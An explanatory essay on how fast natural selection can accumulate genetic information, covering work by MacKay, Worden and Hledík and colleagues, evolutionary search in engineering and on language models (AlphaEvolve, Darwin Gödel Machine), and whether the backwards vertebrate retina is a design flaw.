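According to a summary of the discussion on the website LessWrong, the error is in the step from mutations to deaths. Each mutation may lead to one death on average, but the individuals who die tend to carry more harmful mutations than the survivors, so one death can remove several mutations at once.

If all 3 billion bases of the human genome were meaningful, each copy would pick up about 30 harmful mutations per generation. If each death removed just one, removing them would take 30 deaths for each individual born. But if the average individual already carries 1,400 harmful mutations and parents mate at random, the number varies between individuals with a standard deviation of about √1,400, or 37. When the half with the most mutations dies, the survivors carry about 0.8 standard deviations, or 30 mutations, fewer than the average. Selection then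 removes mutations as fast as they arise, with one death for every survivor.

The inverse square follows from the same reasoning. In a genome with *G* meaningful bases and an error rate of *u* per base, new mutations arrive at a rate of *Gu*. If a fixed share of the bases may be faulty, the number of mutations that selection can remove grows with √*G*. Arrivals and removals are equal when *G* is proportional to 1/*u*².

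Sexual reproduction is essential here because it reshuffles mutations, so each generation again contains some individuals with unusually many and some with unusually few. In an asexual population, a lineage keeps every harmful mutation unless another mutation happens to reverse it. When half the offspring die, selection can preserve a perfect genome only if at least half of the offspring have no new mutations. That requires e^−*Gu* to be at least one half, so *G* can be at most 0.69/*u*, or 69 million bases at the mammalian error rate. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived a similar limit in the 1970s for the first self-copying molecules. Yudkowsky's figure of 100 million is close to 69 million, so his calculation is roughly right for an asexual species.

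### How recombination speeds up the gain

The physicist David MacKay had already worked out the effect of recombination in a 1999 preprint, which he later turned into a textbook chapter. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits. Each bit is 1 for a good version of a gene and 0 for a bad one, and an individual's fitness is the number of 1s. In every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies. Worden's postscript repeats the argument, which uses only the properties of the bell curve.

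At the start every bit is random, so individuals have *G*/2 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. The fitter half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the population mean, a gain of about 0.4√*G* good bits. These survivors mate, and their children take each bit from one parent or the other. The children are as good as their parents on average, but some inherit more good bits than either parent had. Because recombination restores this spread, selection can make a similar gain in the next generation.

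For a genome of 10^8 bits, the first generation gains about 4,000 good bits. The gain shrinks as good bits become more common, because the spread, √(*Gp*(1 − *p*)) for a share *p* of good bits, shrinks too. Added up, these gains would take a large population from half good to almost entirely good in about 2√*G* generations, or 20,000 for 10^8 bits. At one bit per generation, correcting the half that began as 0s would take 50 million generations.

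MacKay found that selection without recombination can add at most roughly one bit per generation. In *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition*, an essay from the newsletter Construction Physics, Brian Potter (2026) explains why mutation alone adds so little. He simulated 100 creatures, each with 200 genes that could be good or bad. Every creature had two children, each gene had a 0.2% chance of flipping, and the fittest 100 children survived. The share of good genes rose steadily, but mutation slowed the rise, because once a creature has more good genes than bad ones, a random change is more likely to spoil a good gene than to repair a bad one. Potter illustrates this with 1,000 genes and a 2% mutation rate. A child of a creature with 600 good genes then loses 12 of them on average and gains 8, for a net loss of four. Selection has to make up this loss before it can improve anything,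 whereas recombination on its own leaves the children's average unchanged.

Potter compares recombination to a simulation in which the economist Brian Arthur built complex electronic circuits by randomly combining simpler ones that already worked. Potter also warns that his creatures are unrealistic in that each gene contributes to fitness independently of the others. Worden's case against MacKay depends on this assumption, called additive fitness.

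### Whether genes add up

Worden calls the assumption absurd. A protein works only if its chain of amino acids folds correctly, and nobody could build one by switching letters of DNA from bad to good in any order. Living cells also depend on cycles of chemical reactions such as the Krebs cycle, which extracts energy from food and needs a different enzyme at each step. If one enzyme fails, the cycle stops however good the others are, so fitness should at least be a product of the genes' contributions rather than a sum. In the eye or the brain, even more parts have to fit together. Worden adds that bad versions of a gene vastly outnumber good ones, so many generations may pass before a good one appears.

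The objection about products is weaker than it seems. If eight enzymes each work 1% better, their product rises by 8.3%, close to the 8% from adding the separate gains. Selection in MacKay's model also depends only on which individuals rank in the top half, and ranking them by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. The serious difficulty arises when one gene is useless or harmful without another. MacKay claimed only that fitness is *locally* close to additive, meaning that many small changes to a working organism have small effects that roughly add up. That is plausible for a population in which everyone has functioning enzymes and some have slightly better ones, but not for the construction of a new enzyme, where Worden's criticism is right.

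Worden argues that MacKay's rate is absurd, using the example of an innovation that takes 40 bits of new design, such as an organ for sensing electric fields. It cannot appear all at once, because only about one individual in 10^12 would have the whole design by chance. He divides it into ten stages of four bits, each giving a 2% advantage. About one individual in 16 has the first stage by chance, and that stage takes some 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, so the species gains 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says he cannot think of any way sex could speed this up.

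He assumes that the stages must come one after another, which is reasonable for a new sense organ but not for improvements in general. Suppose 300 variants were each worth four bits and each gave a 2% advantage independently of the others. In a sexual species they could all spread at the same time, each reaching 99% of the population after about 370 generations. The species would gain 1,200 bits, or about three per generation, although the standard deviation of fitness among its members would never exceed 17%. For a species with four offspring per pair, three bits per generation is three times Worden's limit.

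MacKay objected that in Worden's model, an individual's genes fix its probability of having children, regardless of how good its competitors are. Worden calls this objection a red herring, but it matters for the genome with 1,400 harmful mutations. If each mutation cut the chance of survival by 2% whatever other individuals carried, the average individual's chance of survival would be 0.98^1,400, or less than one in a trillion, and the species would die out. If the animals instead compete for a fixed number of territories, half of them can still survive. Both kinds of death occur in nature. For example, an embryo that cannot develop dies even without rivals. The web essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution* also objects that selection can act on sperm before conception. A gene that helps the sperm carrying it can spread without any animal dying or failing to breed, so the number of offspring does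 not limit this kind of selection.

Worden also objects that MacKay never defined the information he was counting. By the standard of Worden's own example of blue and brown eyes, however, a gene adds one bit when its good version spreads from half the population to all of it. If each gene has some visible effect of its own, MacKay's population gains *G* bits in about 2√*G* generations, an average of √*G*/2 bits per generation. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how often real genes behave independently.

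### Faint biases in many genes

A better definition of the information would separate the effects of selection from those of chance, which also changes genomes. Watkins proposes a way to do this in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. In the paper's thought experiment, Alice is in prison and can send messages to Bob only by breeding fruit flies. For many generations she chooses which flies breed, and then she releases them. Bob catches one and reads the message from its genome. The longest message Alice can reliably send measures how much control selection has over a genome.

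Alice's obvious method is to fix each letter of a short genome exactly, but Eigen's limit then restricts the message to about 0.69/*u* bits. Chris Watkins calculated that with sexual reproduction she can store a much longer message by using a very long genome in which selection makes the right letter only slightly more common than the wrong one at each position. The message is spread thinly over the whole genome and can reach about 0.11/*u*² bits. At the mammalian error rate, this is about 200,000 times what the human genome could hold, so genome size would be the tighter constraint. The result requires a population of more than about 1/(4*u*), or 25 million, and a breeder who always picks the better half. Without sex, the maximum is only of the order of log(*N*)/*u* bits for a population of *N*. Watkins did not know whether natural selection would ever produce such diffuse codes.

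Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, start from a similar idea and measure information by how far selection makes evolution depart from what drift and mutation alone would produce. Let ψ(*u*) be the probability of an outcome *u* with selection and φ(*u*) its probability without. Here *u* stands for an outcome, such as a particular genome or body height, and not for the error rate. The information is then

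*D* = Σ ψ(*u*) log₂[ψ(*u*)/φ(*u*)]

which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If selection fixes 10 letters in a stretch of 100 and leaves the rest to chance, *D* is 20 bits. If evolution started again under the same conditions, those 10 letters would come out the same and most of the other 90 would not.

Their measure of the cost of selection is the variation in fitness within the population,

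*C* = Σ *x w* log₂ *w*

where *x* is the share of individuals with a given genotype and *w* is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. If half the population dies for genetic reasons and the other half has twice the average number of offspring, *C* is exactly one bit. Hledík and colleagues prove that the information gained in a generation is at most *kNC*, where *N* is the population size and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. Kimura and Worden had in effect put the maximum at *C*. For a population of 10,000, the new bound is at least 10,000 times higher.

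Population size matters because selection influences the choice of a parent for each of the *N* individuals in the next generation. Strong selection wastes most of that influence. For example, a new mutation in a population of 100 has a 1% chance of fixation without selection. A breeder who allowed only its carrier to reproduce would make fixation certain, which would add log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, of information but use 6.6 bits of selection. A mild advantage of 0.8% raises the chance of fixation only to 2%. This adds 0.0056 bits of information but uses only about 0.000057 bits of selection in total, so each bit of selection adds about 98 bits of information instead of one.

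Hledík and colleagues attribute the much stricter early limits to models that left out genetic drift. Kimura and Worden used deterministic models, in which selection had to cause the whole of any increase in a gene's frequency. With drift, every new mutation in a finite population eventually disappears or takes over, even if it has no effect, and weak selection slightly changes the odds of each outcome. Strong selection also makes the mutation spread much faster than it would by drift, and keeps removing non-carriers after the mutation is no longer likely to be lost. This uses up variation in fitness without changing the outcome.

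Their result also qualifies the drift barrier. Selection cannot reliably establish any single variant whose effect falls below the barrier, but it can make thousands of such variants slightly more common than they would otherwise be. If they all affect the same trait, the trait can change a great deal even though chance still largely determines what happens to each variant.

Hledík and colleagues tested this in a simulated population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes. Each gene had a good and a bad version, and each good version multiplied fitness by 1.01. Every child inherited each gene at random from one of two parents. Without selection, an individual would have about 500 good versions, with a standard deviation of 16. Selection raised the average until mutation balanced it. The trait then held 88 bits of information, which by their formula corresponds to roughly 670 good versions. No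 single gene held more than about 0.09 bits. Maintaining this information required 0.0012 bits of fitness variation per generation, or one bit of variation for about every 71,000 bits of information. At the same mutation rate, strong selection on single genes would maintain only about 1,400 bits of information per bit of variation.

The simulation answers two of Worden's objections to MacKay. Fitness was the product of the genes' effects, as Worden said it should at least be. He also argued that adding up *G* genes gives only about *G* levels of fitness, which can convey at most log₂(*G*) bits about the body, or about 10 bits for 1,000 genes. But the simulated trait held 88 bits, because the measure depends on how improbable the outcome would be by chance, not on the number of possible outcomes. Worden's main objection remains unanswered, because no gene in the simulation depended on another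 gene to be useful.

Even independent genes interfere with one another when selection is strong. In further runs with 10,000 genes, good versions of some genes were often lost because they occurred in the same individuals as bad versions of others, and very strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection. Populations without recombination maintained less information for any given amount of selection.

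Under Hledík and colleagues' bound, a population with an effective size of 10,000 could in principle gain 600 bits per generation at a cost of only 0.03, and fill a tenth of the human genome with information in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was surely strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions will have reversed some of its effects. They have no general proof of how much information a genome can *maintain*, only formulas for particular models. Their bound allows fast gains, but we would need evidence from actual genomes to know how fast the gains were.

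### How much of the human brain is new

Worden infers from his slower limit that humans have at most a few per cent more design information in their brains than other primates, and that the human brain is mainly a larger version of an existing design. Animals with complex eyes, and so presumably complex brains, existed 540 million years ago, and he estimates that 100 million generations have passed since then. If a species gains at most about one bit per generation and the brain gets a tenth of it, an animal's brain contains no more than about 10 million bits of design information. The human brain has been growing rapidly for only about 2 million years, less than 1% of that time.

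At 25 years per generation, 2 million years is 80,000 generations (Worden writes 10,000, which would make each generation 200 years long). If the brain gained a tenth of a bit per generation, the human addition would be 8,000 bits, or 0.08% of the 10 million. Even if it gained three bits per generation, the addition would be 240,000 bits, or 2.4%.

These percentages divide one maximum by another, so the true percentages could be higher. They assume that earlier animals gained information at close to the maximum rate for 500 million years and kept nearly all of it. If the ancestral brain contained only a million bits, because its lineage gained information more slowly or replaced old designs with new ones, 240,000 extra bits would be a 24% increase. Such a shortfall would be likely if species mostly exchange old complexity for new, as Yudkowsky suggests.

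The estimate also depends on the one-bit limit holding for brains. The limit does not apply if many of the genes behind the recent changes had small and roughly independent effects. At the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues consider possible in principle, 80,000 generations could add 48 million bits, almost five times Worden's total for the whole history of brains. This higher bound removes the mathematical reason for thinking that the human share must be small, but it does not show that the share is large, because it would also raise the maximum for earlier animals.

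Worden uses a separate calculation to reject the proposal by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues that grammar arose in a single rapid event within the last 200,000 years. If the event needed 24 bits of new design and could have happened in any of about 2^13 people alive at the time, he puts its probability at 2^13 × 2^−24, or about 1 in 2,000. He then says that we can safely dismiss any account that requires an event with a probability below one in a billion, but 1 in 2,000 is far above that threshold. If the event had the same chance in each of the 8,000 generations in that period, it would be likely to happen at least once.

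A small addition of information could still have had a large effect. If the cells that produce neurons in an embryo divided one more time, the number of neurons would double, and the instruction for that extra division might take only a few bits. So even if Worden's figure of a few per cent is correct, we could not infer from it how much better the human brain works than a chimpanzee's.

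## Evolutionary search run by engineers

Engineers have imitated natural selection on computers for decades. This removes two of natural selection's handicaps, because engineers choose what to select for and a generation can take seconds instead of years. The method is still random variation followed by selection, so its record in engineering is evidence of how much it can do.

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the best. To design a bridge, for example, an engineer first decides how to describe a bridge as a list of numbers, such as the lengths and thicknesses of its beams. The computer fills 100 such lists at random, and a simulation scores each bridge for strength and weight. The computer then deletes the 50 worst lists, copies the 50 best, and changes a few numbers at random in each copy. Many versions also combine numbers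 from two lists, in imitation of sexual reproduction. The cycle repeats until the scores stop improving.

The engineer also controls how fast a good candidate spreads. In nature, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes hundreds of generations to spread through a population. The computer could fill the whole population with copies of the best bridge in one generation, but the population would then have no variety. A commenter on *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* who tunes such algorithms wrote that the aim is usually to stop good mutations from taking over too quickly.

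### Why larger designs cost so much more

The number of tests a search needs depends mainly on how the parts of a design interact. Suppose a design has 20 parts, each with ten possible settings, only one of which is right. If every part adds to the score independently, an engineer can find all the right settings in at most 200 tests. If the parts work in groups of four, and a group adds nothing to the score until all four settings are right, each group has 10,000 combinations and the five groups take up to 50,000 tests. If nothing works until all 20 parts are right, the search could take up to 10^20 tests. Selection is no help then, because a design with 19 correct parts scores no higher than one with none.

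In the comments on his 2007 post, Yudkowsky discussed genetic algorithms, a common kind of evolutionary algorithm. He thought they could compete with human designers at adjusting a single shape that can be gradually deformed, even against 37 criteria at once, and were acceptable at writing programs of about 37 lines with a clear criterion of success. He wrote that they failed on anything larger because the number of combinations grows exponentially. He also thought simple hill climbing usually does as well as algorithms that imitate sex. MacKay's result on recombination does not contradict this, because mixing two good designs often produces a bad one when parts have to fit together.

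Another commenter recalled a fellow student who had tried to evolve the wiring of a reprogrammable chip. The student needed half a semester to get the chip to pass seven signals from its inputs to its outputs in the right order. A third replied that these algorithms rely on better solutions lying close to good ones, so their success depends on the problem and on how the engineer represents it.

### Three designs from before language models

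Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had more success with a reprogrammable chip in 1996. He wanted a circuit to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using only 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock. A string of 1,800 bits determined the wiring. Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each into the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by how much the output voltage differed between the two pitches. After about 5,000 generations, the best circuit told the two tones apart perfectly. The 250,000 tests alone, at five seconds each, took two weeks.

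Fewer than 40 of the cells mattered. Some had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It apparently depended on physical effects in that piece of silicon which designers of digital circuits deliberately ignore. Because of this dependence, the best circuit's score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, although 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

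In 2006, NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission with antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden described each candidate as a list of instructions for bending a wire, and software simulated how well each shape would transmit and receive. The winning shapes looked like mangled paper clips. In tests of an early version, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional ones. When mission planners changed the satellites' orbit, the team evolved and built a new antenna in about a month.

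The third example was an experiment on evolution itself. In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida, a computer world in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. The ancestor program could only copy itself. Programs earned extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions, with more for harder functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they agree. The shortest known program for it had 19 instructions. Each could be any of 26 kinds, so the chance of writing that exact sequence at random is about 1 in 10^27.

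EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations of 3,600 programs each. It never evolved in 50 further populations that were rewarded only for EQU. In the first 50, the simpler functions served as steps because programs could reuse their parts. Some of the mutations on the way to EQU were harmful when they occurred, so the populations also crossed small fitness valleys. Avida therefore supports Yudkowsky's answer to the creationists, that complex machinery can accumulate in useful stages. But the experimenters chose to reward those stages, and whether a natural environment does so is a separate question for each organ.

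All three designs are within the limits Yudkowsky later described. Thompson's circuit used 100 cells, the antenna is a bent wire, and EQU needs about 19 instructions.

### How much a single test reveals

Engineers usually train neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, by gradient descent rather than evolutionary search. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In gradient descent, engineers calculate how the network's error would change if each weight were slightly larger, then move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation does this calculation for all the weights together, using about twice as much computing as running the network once.

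Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and its error is the squared distance between their current values and the best ones. Testing the network by running it and measuring the error gives one number. Backpropagation gives 1,000 slopes, one for each weight. In this simple case, the slopes give the exact direction to the best values, so a single step of the right length removes the whole error. The whole process takes about as much computation as three tests.

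Suppose an evolutionary algorithm makes 30 randomly altered copies of its current solution each generation and keeps the best. Selection uses only the identity of the best copy, which carries at most log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits, of information. Even with alterations of the ideal size, each generation removes only about 0.4% of the remaining error, so removing 99% of it takes roughly 33,000 tests at 30 per generation.

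A family of methods called evolution strategies gets more from the same tests by using all 30 scores. The computer shifts the original weights towards the alterations that scored well and away from those that scored badly. With *N* copies and *G* weights, a step of the ideal length removes a share of the error of about

*N* / (*G* + *N*)

which is 2.9% here. Removing 99% of the error then takes about 4,700 tests. The number grows in proportion to *G*, so a network with a billion weights would need billions of tests. On real networks, gradient descent also takes many steps, because the slopes change along the way, but each step still costs only about three tests however many weights there are.

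Like natural selection, gradient descent cannot look ahead and can end at a local optimum. It gets more information from each test, but only when someone can calculate how the result would change with each variable. Thompson had no formula for how 1,800 switches affected a voltage, and nothing in nature calculates how an animal's fitness would change with each letter of its genome.

### Evolution strategies on language models

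By this arithmetic, evolution strategies should be hopeless for large language models (LLMs), neural networks with billions of weights that learn to write by predicting text. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a population of only 30 to adjust every weight of models with up to 8 billion. These models had already been trained by gradient descent, and the aim was to improve them at one task. In each round, the computer updates the weights *θ* by

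*θ* → *θ* + (*α*/*N*) Σ *z*ₙ*ε*ₙ

where *ε*ₙ is the random change made to copy *n*, *z*ₙ is how many standard deviations its score was above or below the average, and *α* sets the size of the step.

The main task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies improved one model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5% correct. The best result with GRPO, a standard training method that uses gradients, was 32.5%. Evolution strategies did best on all seven models that Qiu and colleagues tried.

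In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases, usually by a few points. On Countdown with a 1.5-billion-weight model, they measured 53.0% for evolution strategies and 56.4% for GRPO, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% and 14.8%. GRPO's score differs far more between the two studies than the score for evolution strategies, so the original result may be largely due to how Qiu and colleagues set up GRPO. Abdi and colleagues list differences in implementation, settings and evaluation as possible explanations for the discrepancy.

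Even a near tie is remarkable for a method that tries 30 random directions among billions. The earlier training had probably already given the model most of the ability it needed. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that only a small number of directions matter much when someone adjusts a trained model to a new task. If so, *G* in the formula should be that small number instead of the number of weights. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola report that many random changes to a trained model improve it at some task, and that such changes are more common around larger models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a retest with 18 models on school mathematics problems. For each model, the researchers tried 300 random changes at several sizes, kept the 20 with the best scores, and tested those on new problems. In 12 of the models,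 at least some of the 20 still helped.

The remaining directions may matter for other tasks. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and 30 copies, the random part of each step is about 7,000 times as long as the useful part. Abdi and colleagues found that after 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved such a model about 1,000 times further from its starting point than GRPO. The model trained with evolution strategies also became about 10% worse at an older test of common sense, while the GRPO model's performance stayed stable. They tracked only one old skill in one model, but so much random drift could be expected to cause such a loss.

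### Language models as the source of mutations

Since 2023, researchers have also used LLMs to propose the changes in evolutionary algorithms. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, of the same name, from Google DeepMind. A user supplies a working program, however crude, and code that scores it. The system shows an LLM some of the better programs found so far, with their scores, and asks for an improvement. It then runs the edited program, stores the result and repeats.

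The LLM's edits are purposeful, unlike random mutations. In one example, the model adds layers to an image classifier to help the classifier learn more complex features, and replaces the training method with one it describes as generally better.

AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines of code at once, far more than Yudkowsky's 37. Its predecessor, FunSearch, handled 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method that also extends to larger matrices dates from 1969 and takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods, rather than the method itself. It started with a standard gradient-descent program and improved it through 15 successive edits.

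Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The team published these answers, so outsiders can check them. Google's internal gains, including a 1% reduction in the training time of its Gemini models, are harder to verify. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same type matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

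Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent combines an LLM with tools for reading and changing files. In each round, the computer picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting offspring joins the archive if it can still edit code.

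After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a test set drawn from real software projects, up from 20%. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so keeping weaker agents in the archive helped the search cross fitness valleys. Runs without the archive did worse, as did runs in which the original agent made all the changes. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 problems used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Some of the gain on those 50 problems was therefore probably luck, as often happens when one picks the highest of many noisy scores.

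Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents retrain the LLM or change the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, such as Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, whereas natural selection cannot favour an animal for what its descendants might become.

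### Where the gains come from

Novikov and colleagues tested whether selection adds much when an LLM proposes the changes. They gave the LLM the same initial program every time instead of its own best results, and performance on matrix multiplication and on a sphere-packing problem was clearly worse. Performance on matrix multiplication also fell when they used only a small LLM, so both building on earlier results and the quality of the proposals mattered.

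*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems. One method asks an LLM for many separate programs and keeps the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other shows the LLM a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, so the result is unlikely to reflect hostility to the method. But Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, with a budget of $20.

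The one large exception was the sphere-packing problem, where the aim is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve fitted 593, one more than the previous record, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, but this is also one of the problems on which Novikov and colleagues found that evolution helped. Selection may therefore matter most when a good answer takes many steps to reach.

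People also did much of the work. On one of the nine problems, where lower is better, all the methods improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to let the programs search a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

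Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the edits in 121 runs of four such systems. The most common kind of edit adjusted a numerical setting, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines that the LLMs added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Pelleriti and colleagues also applied ordinary numerical tuning to 15 programs taken from the middle of a run. Within 24 tests, tuning matched or beat the run's final result in 13 cases.

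For each of 36 moments when a run had set a new record, they also gave an LLM the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically recovered about 76% of the original score. Blount's citrate-eating bacteria depended on rare accidents, whereas an LLM given the same problem again tends to produce a similarly good solution.

AlphaEvolve's mutations come from a model trained on text that people wrote, and that model can change several interdependent parts at once for a reason, as Yudkowsky's programmer can. So the success of these systems is weak evidence about what blind selection can do. If anything, AlphaEvolve supports the feasibility argument's claim that engineers can do better than a blind process.

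The failure of blind algorithms to produce large designs is also weak evidence against the feasibility argument. Thompson's run tested 250,000 circuits, whereas Baum roughly estimates that natural selection has tested at least 10^30 organisms. A method that stalls at 100 logic cells after two weeks might still produce a brain if it could test that many candidates.

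## The backwards retina of vertebrates

The vertebrate retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, is the standard example of bad design by natural selection because it seems to be the wrong way round. Light has to cross several layers of nerve cells, up to a fifth of a millimetre thick in total according to Science News, before it reaches the receptors that detect it. The receptors pass their signals forwards, towards the lens, to nerve cells whose fibres run across the front of the retina and leave the eye together through a hole. The hole has no receptors, so each eye has a blind spot. Octopus eyes also have a lens and a retina, but their receptors face the light and the nerve fibres leave from behind, so they have no blind spot.

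Yudkowsky argues in *An Alien God* that selection cannot correct the vertebrate layout because no single mutation reroutes the receptors and their nerves together. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he applies the example to minds, arguing that an engineer who wanted people to maximise their descendants would have given them that goal directly instead of a taste for sugar and sex, just as an engineer would not have built the retina backwards.

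Engineers did build something similar, however. For decades, most digital cameras had image sensors with metal wiring in front of the light-sensitive layer, because that layout was easier to make. Around 2010, manufacturers began to sell many phones and cameras with the layers reversed. Unlike vertebrates, they could abandon the old layout as soon as the new one became affordable.

The octopus and vertebrate retinas probably began with different folds. *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* proposes that the octopus retina formed when a light-sensitive patch sank inwards, so its receptors still faced the light. In the ancestors of vertebrates, the patch bulged outwards into a transparent ball, with receptors on the surface and nerve fibres inside. An opaque layer later covered the outside. Light could then reach the receptors at the back only through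 the ball, so it met the nerve fibres first. This is a hypothesis, but it shows how each step could help an animal see and still lead to a backwards retina.

### How many generations an eye needs

Vertebrates have had plenty of time to improve their eyes. In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long selection would take to turn a flat patch of light-sensitive cells into an eye like a fish's. In their model the patch sinks into a cup, its opening narrows, and a lens forms inside it. Every small change sharpens the image. The whole transformation took 1,829 steps, each a 1% change in a length, a width or optical density.

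They then calculated the proportional change in one generation as

*R* = *h*²*iV*

Here *h*² is the heritable share of the variation, which they set at 0.5. The strength of selection, *i*, is the number of standard deviations by which the parents exceed the population average, and *V* is the standard deviation as a fraction of that average. They set both at 0.01. These values give a change of 0.005% per generation, so each step takes about 199 generations and the whole eye about 364,000. For a small animal that breeds once a year, this is less than half a million years.

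Nilsson and Pelger called their estimate pessimistic because they assumed weak selection and added the steps end to end, although several features could change at once. But they also made assumptions that shorten the estimate: the patch starts with working receptors, heritable variation never runs out, and the animal's nerves and brain always keep up with the better image. The estimate is also much shorter than one for a chain of new genes that depend on one another, because the shape of the eye, like height, varies continuously.

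The model includes no nerves, so it applies whichever way the receptors face. It is evidence that selection can build a camera eye quickly when every small step improves the image. Nobody has described a comparable series of steps that would turn a finished retina round.

### Cells that carry light

The main reason to doubt that the layout is a mistake is the Müller cells, support cells that span the retina. In *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, Franze, Grosche and colleagues (2007) removed the receptors from fresh guinea-pig eyes, shone light into them, and photographed what came through the remaining layers. The light emerged in a nearly regular pattern of bright spots. Dyes showed that the clear channels through the retina, two to three thousandths of a millimetre wide, were Müller cells.

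An optical fibre keeps light inside because its core has a higher refractive index than its surroundings, which means that light travels more slowly in the core. Franze and colleagues measured an index of 1.380 in the columns of Müller cells and 1.358 in the nerve cells around them. They calculated that this difference is large enough, and the cells thick enough, to guide even deep red light. They then used infrared lasers to hold single living cells between two glass fibres, and sent green light from one fibre towards the other. When the fibres were slightly out of line, up to nine times as much light reached the second fibre with a cell in between as without one.

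The baseline for that figure was misaligned fibres with no cell, so it does not mean that Müller cells make the image nine times brighter. The team found the same clear channels in the eyes of living guinea pigs, but *In vivo cellular-resolution imaging of retina* notes that studies of Müller cells in living eyes are still limited.

In SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina*, Amichai Labin and Erez Ribak made the stronger claim that the retina had developed its inverted shape to improve vision. They based this on a computer model of the human retina, in which Müller cells caught light from the centre of the pupil and guided it to the cones, the receptors for sharp daytime vision. Light from other angles leaked out and reached the rods, which serve night vision, so the cones received less stray light.

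Their simulation shows how Müller cells might improve an inverted retina, but they did not compare it with a retina whose receptors face the light and need no guides through nerve tissue. Their account of the benefits also changed. At first they found that the cells treated blue, green and red light almost alike, and counted this as an advantage because the eye cannot focus all colours at the same distance. In a 2014 paper, covered in The Scientist's *Guiding Light*, Labin and colleagues found that Müller cells separate colours, and they counted that as an advantage too. The later finding may be more accurate, but if they would have counted either result in the layout's favour, neither is strong evidence for it. Gould and Lewontin saw the same weakness in adaptationist explanations.

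### Saving space and supplying the receptors

*Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina* (2009) accepts that the tissue in front of the receptors loses some light and blurs the image, but argues that the layout saves space, especially in small eyes. An eye needs a gap between the lens and the receptors to focus the image. In an inverted retina, the nerve cells sit inside that gap. If they sat behind the receptors, the eyeball would have to be larger.

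Suppose the nerve cells form a layer 0.2 mm thick. If the receptors lie 1 mm from the centre of the eye, putting this layer outside them increases the eye's radius to 1.2 mm and its volume by 73%. If they lie 12 mm from the centre, roughly as in a human eye, the volume increases by only 5%. So the inverted layout could have been an advantage for small early vertebrates, and could still be one for a fish larva, but it saves people very little space.

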